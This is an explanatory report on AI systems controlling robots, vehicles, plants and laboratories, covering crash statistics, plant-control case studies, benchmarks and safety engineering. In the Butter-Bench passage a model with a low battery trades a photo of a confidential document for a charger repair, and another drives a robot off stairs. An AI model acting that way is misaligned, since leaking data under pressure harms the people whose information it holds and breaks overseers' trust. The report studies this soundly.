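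Machines built for one site can do much better than humanoids. HumanoidMegaHub reports that the Japanese retailer Aeon runs more than 90 robots in a new logistics centre at three to four times human productivity. A manager with a large, steady flow of boxes therefore has little reason to choose a humanoid. Humanoids make more sense where the work changes often or the building is hard to alter, but those conditions also make the job harder for a learned model.

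### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence that AI can control a dangerous machine among the public comes from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's driving with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

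| Kind of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% fewer |
| Serious injury or death, all types | 85% fewer |

The last figure is the least certain because there were so few such crashes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99% fewer. Deaths alone are too rare to compare. American drivers have roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, which implies

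$$56.7 \times \frac{1.26}{100} \approx 0.7$$

deaths over Waymo's distance. Even a car no safer than a human driver might easily have had none.

Waymo employees wrote the paper, and the comparison depends on estimates of how many crashes by human drivers go unreported to the police. Insurance claims offer a partial check, because drivers and victims have a financial reason to file them. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. The two methods have different weaknesses, but both show a large reduction, so a large benefit on these streets is very likely. The benefit may not extend to snow, motorways or cities that Waymo has not mapped.

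A system that performs well on average can still have a specific fault. In late 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The local school district reported about 20 cases, and Waymo recalled its software. Unlike one human driver's bad habit, a software fault is present in every car that runs the software, though a working fix also reaches every car.

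### Tesla's delay

Tesla's troubles with Optimus are partly mechanical. In January 2025 Musk expected deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026. By October 2026 he had pushed that back to around the end of 2027 and blamed the hands, durability and AI. 易 reports that Tesla's managers said most of the robot's electromechanical design was settled, but the hands' custom gears, structure and long-term reliability still needed work. A hand has to fit many small moving parts into little space and survive thousands of hours of gripping and knocks.

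Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk expects the slowest part of the supply chain to limit how fast Tesla can build it. The AI also needs more work. Tesla plans to put a faster chip, AI5, into the robot around April 2027. In October, Musk promised that within one or two months there would be a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. The number of hours the hands last would be better evidence than such a video that the robot is ready to sell.

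Musk has since given a similar date for production. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, published on 4 December 2026, puts the start of AI5 production in the second quarter of 2027. That leaves little time for an April installation. This schedule also means that Tesla expects to expand production and make its first outside deliveries at about the same time, before many customers have tested the robot. Musk has told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

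### Testing the sceptics and the developers

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, is one of the best-known critics of the humanoid boom. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human dexterity depends heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while developers train robots mostly on images, which don't record pressure or slip. Brooks therefore expects today's methods to fall well short of human dexterity, and predicts that most successful "humanoids" 15 years from now will have wheels. He also co-founded Robust.AI, which sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

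The evidence supports Brooks about current factory work. Humanoids there are slow and mostly on trial, and Galbot chose wheels for its heavy-duty industrial model. His claim about touch is less secure. In Xiaomi's experiment, more recordings from camera-equipped grippers raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 26% to 75%, so robots can learn much useful handling without human-like touch. But the task was putting away shoes, which is much easier than threading a cable, and a 75% success rate is far too low for most paid work. Tesla's problems with gears and wear don't settle whether robots need human-like touch either, because a hand can break however well its software was trained.

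AgiBot is much more optimistic. The Shanghai Municipal Government quotes AgiBot's Yao as predicting large-scale deployment in factories in 2026 and 2027. The company says its first factory workstation took four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks. If so, installation has become much faster for jobs the robot can already do. These figures don't cover new tasks, on which robot models do worst.

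AgiBot's sales forecast looks much too high. In July it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint's data imply that it shipped 9,700 in the first half and about 4,600 in the third quarter, slightly below its quarterly average for the first half. To reach the low end of its forecast, AgiBot would have to ship more than 25,000 in the last quarter, over one and a half times what the whole industry shipped in the third. The forecast may have included robots that Counterpoint does not count as humanoids.

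Some outside forecasts of humanoid sales were too low. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 for all of 2026, according to Fortune, but the industry, which is overwhelmingly Chinese, passed 38,000 in nine months. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's first-half revenue at close to 2 billion yuan, nearly twice its total for 2025. Demand is clearly strong, but most of these robots entertain visitors, serve researchers or record data, so sales are weak evidence of how well they do factory work. Repeat orders from factories that have run humanoids for a year, with a count of human interventions, would be much stronger evidence.

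## How AI is given control of factories, laboratories and infrastructure

A chemical plant already has valves, pumps and sensors under computer control, so an AI system needs only a connection and permission to change settings. It doesn't need the working hands, balance and charged battery that a humanoid robot must have to do anything useful. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, AI has adjusted two valves on a distillation tower for more than four years. More recently, large language models have designed experiments for automated laboratories, written code for factory controllers and programmed drones. Most language-model systems in industry are still prototypes, and the best-documented AI systems in routine use work within strict limits that engineers set.

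### The layers of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from the machinery up to the company's office computers. The table applies the model to a data centre's cooling system. The uses of AI in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with other agencies from the US and six other countries.

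| Level | In a cooling plant | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | thermometers, pumps, valves, fans | supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs that hold the water at its setpoint | small models that detect faults or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | operators' screens and alarms | early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3: site supervision | records of past readings, maintenance plans | predicting repairs, advising operators |
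| 4 and 5: business networks | purchasing, energy accounts, office computers | language models and agents that analyse exported data |

In nearly all of these uses, the AI only reads data. A model with access to a site's records may predict that a pump bearing will fail next month, but it can't stop the pump unless someone also gives it a way to send commands.

The simplest way to give AI control of a plant is to let it write setpoints at level 2 or 3 of the control hierarchy. The programmable logic controller (PLC) still makes the fast corrections, so a large model can take a minute to choose a water temperature and can run in a distant data centre. Even a model on the business network, with no connection to the machinery, can affect the plant if staff follow the maintenance schedule it writes.

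### Five degrees of authority

Suppose the chillers in this cooling plant supply water at 7 °C, and the servers give off one megawatt of heat. On a cool evening, an AI system calculates that supplying warmer water would save electricity. If the calculation is wrong, the consequences depend on how much authority the operator has given the system.

| What the AI may do | What people still decide | What a wrong output can do |
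|---|---|---|
| Advise that warmer water would save power | whether to act, and by how much | mislead an operator |
| Propose a setpoint, such as 9 °C | whether to approve that number | cause trouble if nobody checks it properly |
| Change the setpoint between 6 and 10 °C | the limits, and when to switch the AI off | waste power or warm the servers somewhat |
| Command pumps, valves and chillers directly | the goal, and when to take over | stop the cooling or damage equipment |
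| Rewrite the PLC's program | what to test, and whether to install it | leave a hidden fault or remove the limits |

Fixed limits give good protection when the AI controls one value, but they can fail when it controls several. The rise in the water's temperature as it passes the servers is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{\dot m\, c}$$

where $P$ is the heat it removes, $\dot m$ is the flow and $c$ is the heat capacity of water, about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. At 40 kilograms a second the water warms by 6 °C, so it enters at 7 °C and leaves at 13 °C. Now suppose the AI may also reduce the flow to 15 kilograms a second, which is enough when the servers are nearly idle. If it chooses that flow and 10 °C water while the servers are busy, the water has to warm by 16 °C and leaves at 26 °C, which may be too warm to cool them. Both settings are within their limits, so the engineers would also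 need a limit on the combination.

The time available to correct a mistake matters more when the AI has direct control. If it turns off the chillers in a cooling system whose pipes and tanks hold 50 tonnes of water, the water warms by one degree about every three and a half minutes, and operators have perhaps half an hour to respond. If it stops the pumps instead, the cold water stops circulating and the servers can overheat within minutes.

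A mistake in the PLC's program may have no effect for months. For example, the AI might rewrite the rule that starts a standby pump and name the wrong sensor. The plant would run normally until the main pump failed. The program may also contain the limits on the AI's setpoints, so an AI that can rewrite it can remove them. This is one reason to keep safety functions outside any program the AI can change. A pressure switch, for instance, can stop a compressor whatever the PLC commands.

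### From advice to control in two working plants

Google moved from AI advice to automatic AI control of its data-centre cooling within two years. In 2016, its AI laboratory DeepMind helped build a system that recommended settings, which operators checked and entered. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly in several working data centres.

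Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software chose the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits. It discarded actions if its predictions about them were too uncertain. A local control system checked the commands against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, which would return the plant to its conventional rules.

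The operators had asked for automation because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. A decision every five minutes comes to 288 a day, and if an operator needed one minute to check and enter each, that would take almost five hours. Human approval of every change is therefore hard to sustain.

Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and about 30% below it nine months later. These figures compare the centres with their own past, so other changes at the sites could account for some of the saving. The figures cover only cooling, not the electricity that the servers use. The AI found some methods that surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to make colder water than usual, but Google kept the AI's limits narrow at first and accepted smaller savings.

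The Yokkaichi plant belonged to the Japanese chemical company JSR during the first trial and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Its tower purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers ran most of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, helped replace those manual adjustments with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes the steps. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI there, so its early mistakes did no damage. They retrained it whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.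 For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. After that, the AI controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and automatic shutdowns still active.

Yokogawa (2022) announced that the AI had run the process for 35 days in a row. According to Control Global, nobody had to take over during those 840 hours, and all the product met its specification. Operators making one adjustment every 15 minutes would have made more than 3,300 in that time. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant officially adopted the system after about a year of further use. The system has since run through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and the company attributes no problems to the AI.

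ENEOS reports that steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions are about 40% lower than under manual control. Yokogawa specifies that this refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant is smaller. The comparison also doesn't show that AI was better than the best conventional controller engineers could have built, although Yokogawa says existing methods could not handle the job. The AI's four years of service are stronger evidence than the percentage. It controls only two valves, but the conditions are demanding because outdoor temperatures vary by about 40 °C and the feedstock changes daily.

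### Language models that issue commands and write control code

Google and ENEOS each trained an AI system for one kind of equipment. A language model is slower and less predictable, but it can use a manual, a maintenance log or an operator's request without separate training for each plant.

Few such systems have reached production. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) screened 2,341 publications and analysed 88. Three-quarters of the 88 described prototypes or early validation, and only eight (9.1%) offered evidence from something close to real deployment. Most of the systems assisted users, monitored equipment or optimised a process. Their developers often reported invented or unstable outputs, slow responses and poor performance outside the original task. Companies may not publish details of the systems they use, so the review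 probably misses some commercial deployments.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) shows how a language model can issue commands without direct access to motors. A digital twin, a software model of the plant kept current by sensor data, gives the language model a text description of the equipment's state and a list of available operations. The language model plans a task and writes a command in a fixed format. Ordinary software reads the command and calls the corresponding operation, such as moving a workpiece to the next station. Xia tested this approach in prototypes, including a modular production system, and found that most commands were correct. But the twin must be accurate, because a sensible command can cause a collision if the twin shows a station as empty when it holds a workpiece. Xia concludes that people still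 need to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

A model that writes PLC code has more authority if the code goes straight to a machine. The assistant described in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) can discuss the plant, write code, compile it (translate it into a form the controller can run) and install it on the PLC. The engineer still has to request the code, start the compilation and confirm the installation. Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated the assistant on a real sorting machine that pushes chrome, red and black discs onto a conveyor. When the engineer asked for a new sequence of discs, the assistant wrote code that used the machine's actual sensor names, and the machine ran it.

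The lists of sensors and signals weren't enough, so Kersting and Benndorf also had to explain where the disc magazines stood, which way the belt moved and in what order the discs reached the sorting cylinders. Their demonstration shows that the whole process from chat to machine is possible, but they have not yet measured how often the code works.

They summarise results from three other systems that give some idea of the error rates:

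| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | code for a manufacturing test site | success rose from 47% to 72% with automatic checks |
| Agents4PLC | 23 programming tasks | 68% of easy and 42.3% of medium tasks passed formal checks |
| Spec2Control | 65 test cases for industrial control diagrams | 98.6% of connections correct |

The Agents4PLC result came from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and current models would probably do better. Spec2Control also cut engineering work by 94% to 96%, which explains the commercial interest. Siemens and other automation companies already sell coding assistants.

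Small error rates add up here, as they do in a robot's long jobs. At 98.6% accuracy, about half of all diagrams with 50 connections would contain at least one mistake if errors were independent. Compiling the code wouldn't catch most of these mistakes, because code that opens the wrong valve can still compile, so engineers also have to test it on a simulated plant or on spare hardware.

### A laboratory that runs GPT-5's experiments

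In a collaboration between OpenAI and the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed thousands of experiments that automated equipment carried out in Boston. The companies wanted to make protein more cheaply with cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. Many ingredients interact, so finding a good mixture takes many trials.

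In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of work over six months. GPT-5 planned a plate of 384 small wells, with 78 different mixtures each repeated four times and the remaining wells used for controls and calibration. Software checked the layout, volumes and ingredients before any equipment moved. Robotic arms carried the plate between machines that dispensed liquids, kept the mixtures warm and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

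The best mixture produced protein at $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields:

$$\frac{\$1{,}676}{2.4} \approx \$698, \qquad \frac{\$1{,}283}{3.04} \approx \$422$$

The new mixture was about 23% cheaper per litre and yielded 27% more protein. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580.

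GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the improvement. In the first round, repeats of the same mixture often gave very different results, and staff changed several stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. After the third round, they improved the cell extract and the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that described the previous record. Costs fell sharply in the next round, but the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The previous record came from another laboratory, and Ginkgo's staff tested the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes, where yields are much higher than in the plates. OpenAI says the result covers only one protein and one production system.

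GPT-5 nevertheless had considerable authority. It chose the mixtures, and software rather than a person checked each design. People controlled the list of ingredients. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additions, and staff bought those they could find commercially. A bad design would probably have wasted no more than a plate, since each well held only 20 millionths of a litre. The checks that Smith and colleagues describe test whether the equipment can carry out an experiment properly. A laboratory that handled dangerous microbes would also need to check whether an experiment should be run at all, and OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of work has implications for biosecurity.

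### General-purpose models operating robots

Tests on robots provide a different kind of evidence, because the models work with equipment that nobody adapted for them. Most of these tests have used small, cheap machines, so mistakes do little harm.

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, put language models in charge of a wheeled robot in a real office. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in practical jobs. The robot's own software handled steering and obstacle avoidance, while the model looked at photos and a map, exchanged messages with people and chose actions such as "drive" or "dock". The job was to deliver butter, and the researchers also divided this job into five smaller tasks. Each model tried each task five times. Three people who did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand operated the same robot through a web page.

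| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
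| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the models is uncertain. Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts (40%), only one more than Claude. Sharrock and colleagues also attribute Claude's 60% at route planning to luck, because the robot drifted round a corner after repeated failures.

Models drove the robot towards stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. Even then, one model drove it off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning to people. Nobody can list every physical limit of a complicated machine in its instructions. In another test, the researchers made the battery run low and offered to repair an apparently broken charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, possibly because it hadn't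 recognised the document as confidential.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones have improved quickly at programming robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of employees, eight people in total and none of them robotics experts, tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the task alone because it failed to connect to the robot.

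*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. But it still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards the start, but didn't correct well when the ball rolled off course.

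Anthropic and Andon Labs then tested AI models on a surveillance job for a drone. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports tests of 15 models on five parts of the job: build a map of an office from video, work out the drone's position, fly between rooms, find a particular person and follow them. The models wrote programs to do these tasks, and the standard to beat was set by programs that Andon Labs wrote with the help of coding agents. Most of the tests ran in simulation.

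The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the standard on four of the five parts in its best runs, but on average it did so on only three. It was weakest at building the map. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon's program did, but it couldn't get from room to room and flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The tests used slow flight in a single office, so they provide little evidence about flying outdoors or around crowds.

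In the Fetch and drone tests, the model mainly wrote a program that then ran the machine. It is harder for the model to control the machine directly, choosing each movement from the latest image. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models can navigate a drone well this way but often fail to follow the required command format or to stop when they should.

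Models seem to be improving faster at connecting to unfamiliar equipment than at predicting how that equipment will behave. Connecting a model to a machine used to take a specialist, or hours of work by an amateur, which kept AI away from many machines. As connecting becomes easier, more people will be able to give a model control of equipment that it can't yet operate reliably.

### What the security agencies advise

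On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Its first principle is to understand AI, including how it fails, and to train staff accordingly. The second is to consider whether a plant needs AI or whether established technology would do the job, and to control the data that suppliers receive. The third is to set clear responsibilities and to test AI away from live equipment before testing it on that equipment. The fourth is to monitor the AI and prepare a way to carry on without it.

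The guidance is strictest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The agencies say this is because these models can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the warning covers decisions such as whether a boiler is fit to restart. It doesn't rule out using language models to summarise maintenance reports or draft code for an engineer to test.

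For other AI, CISA recommends limiting active control without a human in the loop, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. In the guidance's fictional example, an AI system has much less authority. It uses read-only data to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and staff decide what to repair. The targets are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. If the AI is wrong, the plant may replace parts too early.

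The agencies also prefer plants to send data out to an AI system without giving that system permanent access to the control network. This works well when the AI only gives advice, but an AI that changes setpoints needs a connection back into that network, which the operator has to build and protect. Google's system was far from the design the agencies prefer, because it kept its cloud software in constant contact with the cooling plant. Some suppliers also now sell devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA advises buyers to insist on being able to turn such features off.

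Companies that favour wider use of AI cite energy savings, steadier operation and less repetitive work for operators. A Google operator quoted by Gamble and Gao argued that "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." In Control Global, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS makes a narrower case. Sakura would keep conventional controllers where they work well, use AI where people still have to make frequent adjustments, and never rely on it as the only safety barrier. The official guidance, co-written by the US intelligence agency NSA, similarly advises operators to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed to the document.

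The main disagreement is over how long a person should keep approving each change. ENEOS stopped this after six months, and Google's operators wanted to stop because it was too much work. Anthropic expects the same pressure with robots, as more reliable models make human oversight look like a burden. The agencies are right that people notice things a model misses, but someone who has approved thousands of good recommendations is likely to check the next one less carefully, and CISA itself warns that operators may rely too much on AI and lose their manual skills. For small adjustments every few minutes, well-tested limits and an automatic return to conventional control probably protect a plant better than human approval does. Human approval is more valuable for rare changes with large consequences, such as new PLC code or wider limits, because an engineer has time to test them first.

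## How people are protected from machines run by learned software

Limits on a setpoint can protect pumps and chillers from a bad AI decision. A robot that works near people also needs limits on its speed, force or distance from them, and these have to act within a fraction of a second. Engineers have built such limits into machines for decades. Most of them still work when a neural network chooses the movements, because they don't depend on why the machine moves. They work less well for robots that have to balance, touch people or share a home with them.

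### Hazards, fences and emergency stops

Machine safety starts with a risk assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out the usual steps. The manufacturer defines what the machine is for and how people are likely to misuse it. It then lists the hazards, estimates how likely each is to injure someone and how severe the injury would be, and decides which risks it has to reduce.

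The manufacturer must first try to remove the hazard through design, for example by making a robot arm lighter and slower. It then adds protection, such as a fence, against any remaining risks. Warnings and training come last because people may not read a warning sign.

The gate in the fence needs an interlock, a device that stops the machine when the gate opens and prevents a restart until it closes. If a person could reach the arm before it stops, the gate must also stay locked until the danger has passed. The machine must also stop, or be unable to start, if part of the interlock fails, so that a cut wire doesn't leave a worker unprotected.

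Under European law, the red emergency-stop button is "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". If a worker takes one second to notice the danger and hit the button, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre before it begins to slow.

### Distance and force

Many newer workplaces have no fence. A laser scanner measures how close people are, and the robot stops when someone comes too near. A simplified formula for the distance at which it must start to react is

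$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + B$$

where $v_h$ is the person's walking speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the reaction time of the sensor and controller, $t_s$ the time the robot then takes to stop, and $B$ the distance it covers while braking. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. Then

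$$S = 1.6 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 \text{ m}$$

A real installation adds allowances for measurement error and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor's detection zone before the sensor responds.

An extra 0.3 seconds of reaction delay raises the distance to

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.88 \text{ m}$$

The person and the robot both keep moving until the robot reacts, so a longer delay requires more distance between them. A robot that relies on its foundation model to detect people might take 0.6 seconds to react, as in the earlier example of a moved cup, and would need 2.4 metres of separation. Few workshops have that much free space around every machine, so the signal to stop normally comes from a separate, faster sensor.

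If a robot and a person have to work within arm's reach, engineers limit force instead. In 2016, ISO published a technical specification, TS 15066, with limits for each part of the body based mainly on when contact starts to hurt. For the chest it allows 140 newtons of steady pressure and twice as much in a brief blow. The peak force of a blow is roughly

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_h} + \frac{1}{m_r}$$

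where $v$ is the speed of contact, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, $m_h$ its effective mass and $m_r$ the moving mass of the robot. The specification uses 40 kg and 25,000 newtons per metre for the chest. If the robot's moving mass is 10 kg, $\mu$ is 8 kg and a blow at 1 m/s produces about 447 newtons, well over the limit of 280. The arm would have to slow to about 0.6 m/s.

This is why robots that share space with people are usually light and slow. The calculation also assumes blunt contact, so a robot that stays within the force limit can still cut someone if its gripper holds a knife.

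### How reliable a safety function must be

A scanner, its controller and the switch that cuts the robot's power together form a safety function, a separate mechanism that brings the machine to a safe state when it detects a hazard. Industrial robots commonly need safety functions at "performance level d" of the standard ISO 13849, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Designers usually meet this level with two channels that check each other, so that the machine stops if, for example, two switches on the same gate disagree.

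A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running, but ten thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate 40 million hours annually. Across that fleet, a safety function that only just met the requirement could fail dangerously up to 40 times a year. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because a failure can injure someone only if they are in danger before a technician finds it.

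Engineers can calculate such figures for simple parts from known failure rates, but no comparable data exist for a large neural network. By the $3/n$ rule of thumb for success rates, they would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below one per million hours. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days to complete those hours, and a new version of the model would in principle need a new test. Safety engineers therefore have a strong reason to keep the learned model out of the safety function.

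### What learned software changes

An assessor can look up every point that a welding arm with a fixed program will visit, but can't do the same for an arm controlled by a VLA model, which may take different routes on two attempts at the same task. Psiris and colleagues list limited interpretability as a drawback of robot foundation models. After a near miss, engineers may not be able to find the cause inside the network, so they can't be certain that retraining has removed it.

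One solution is to assume that the robot may make any movement its motors allow and pick up anything within reach. This assumption is sound, but it makes a strong robot look very dangerous, because a humanoid that can lift a 20 kg box can also hit hard. The home-robot maker 1X partly avoids the problem by making its NEO humanoid soft-bodied and light, at about 30 kg.

A developer may replace a robot's model every month, whereas a fixed program can stay the same for ten years. The European Union calls a change a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, requires new protective measures, and was not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Monthly updates that the manufacturer planned from the start may fall outside this definition. However, the original risk assessment has to cover foreseeable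 changes in self-evolving behaviour, which is hard to do for a model that nobody has trained yet.

Legs make even stopping difficult, since a two-legged robot falls without power. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.7} \approx 7 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 25 km/h, seven times the speed of the arm above. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land more slowly, but it could still injure a child. European law requires that a power failure must not create a hazard and that no moving part may fall. For a legged robot, this probably means reserve power and a controlled way to kneel or sit down. That manoeuvre depends on balance software, which then becomes part of the safety function and needs the same reliability as the switch on a gate.

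### A simple layer that overrides the learned one

Developers can use the learned model to carry out the task and put a small, verified program between it and the motors. The program passes on safe commands and changes unsafe ones only as much as needed to make them safe. It can be based on control barrier functions, which Aaron Ames and other control engineers developed in the 2010s.

The engineer first chooses a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ (its position, speed and surroundings) that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. The aim is to keep $h(x) \geq 0$ at all times. To achieve it, the program allows only commands for which

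$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -a\,h(x)$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and the robot may approach quickly. Near the boundary it may approach only slowly, and at the boundary it may not approach at all. If the robot always used the whole allowance, $h$ would follow the curve

$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-at}$$

which gets ever closer to zero but never crosses it. Any other permitted behaviour keeps $h$ on or above that curve.

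Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If $d$ is the distance between them in metres, then $h = d - 0.5$. When the robot approaches at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes $v \leq a(d - 0.5)$. The table uses $a = 2$ per second and a learned model that always outputs a speed of 1 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed | Speed after the check |
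|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

This version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A more realistic one subtracts the braking distance too:

$$h = d - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $b$ is the deceleration the brakes can deliver. For a robot with many joints, the program solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

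$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{model}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \geq -a\,h(x)$$

Here $u_{\text{model}}$ is the command from the learned model and $u^*$ is the command that the motors receive. For many machines the constraint is linear in $u$, so an ordinary computer can solve the problem hundreds of times a second.

The proof covers only the small program, which checks every command regardless of its source. A developer can therefore replace the network, even if it has billions of parameters, without redoing the proof.

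### Where the override fails

The proof doesn't cover errors in the program's inputs. If a camera measures a person's distance as 1.2 metres when it is 0.7, the program in the example permits a speed of 1.4 m/s instead of 0.4. Engineers can allow for a measurement error of known size by subtracting it from the measured distance. They can't do this when the software fails to detect a person, because there is no distance to correct, and the program then applies no speed limit.

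Sensors that detect anything solid, such as laser scanners, react to a worker in unusual clothing as readily as to one in overalls. In this respect they are safer than networks that must first recognise a human being. But a robot that treats every object as a person can't pick anything up, so it also has to distinguish objects from people. This is harder in homes, where there are children on the floor, glass doors and people under blankets.

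People also move. If the person in the example walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes

$$v \leq 2(d - 0.5) - 1.6$$

At 1.3 metres the robot has to stand still, and at 0.8 metres it has to retreat at 1 m/s. An arm bolted to the floor can't retreat, and a humanoid between two approaching people may have nowhere to go. The guarantee holds only if the robot always has a permitted action that its motors can perform. A wet floor can also break the guarantee, because if the wheels grip half as well as the engineers assumed, the braking distance in the earlier calculation doubles from 0.2 metres to 0.4.

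A deeper limitation is that $h$ covers only hazards that someone has expressed as a formula. Distance, speed, force and the edge of a work area are easy to express this way. It is harder to write a formula that stops a robot from handing a toddler a bottle of bleach, which can do serious harm however gently the robot moves. In such cases the learned model's judgement may be the only protection. Control barrier functions therefore protect well against collisions in a warehouse but much less well against the full range of hazards in a kitchen.

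### Injuries on record

Most known robot deaths involve ordinary industrial machines. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH, identified 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017, or between one and two a year. Most involved a stationary robot that struck a worker, often during maintenance. Fences protect people well while they stay outside, but maintenance can require workers to go inside.

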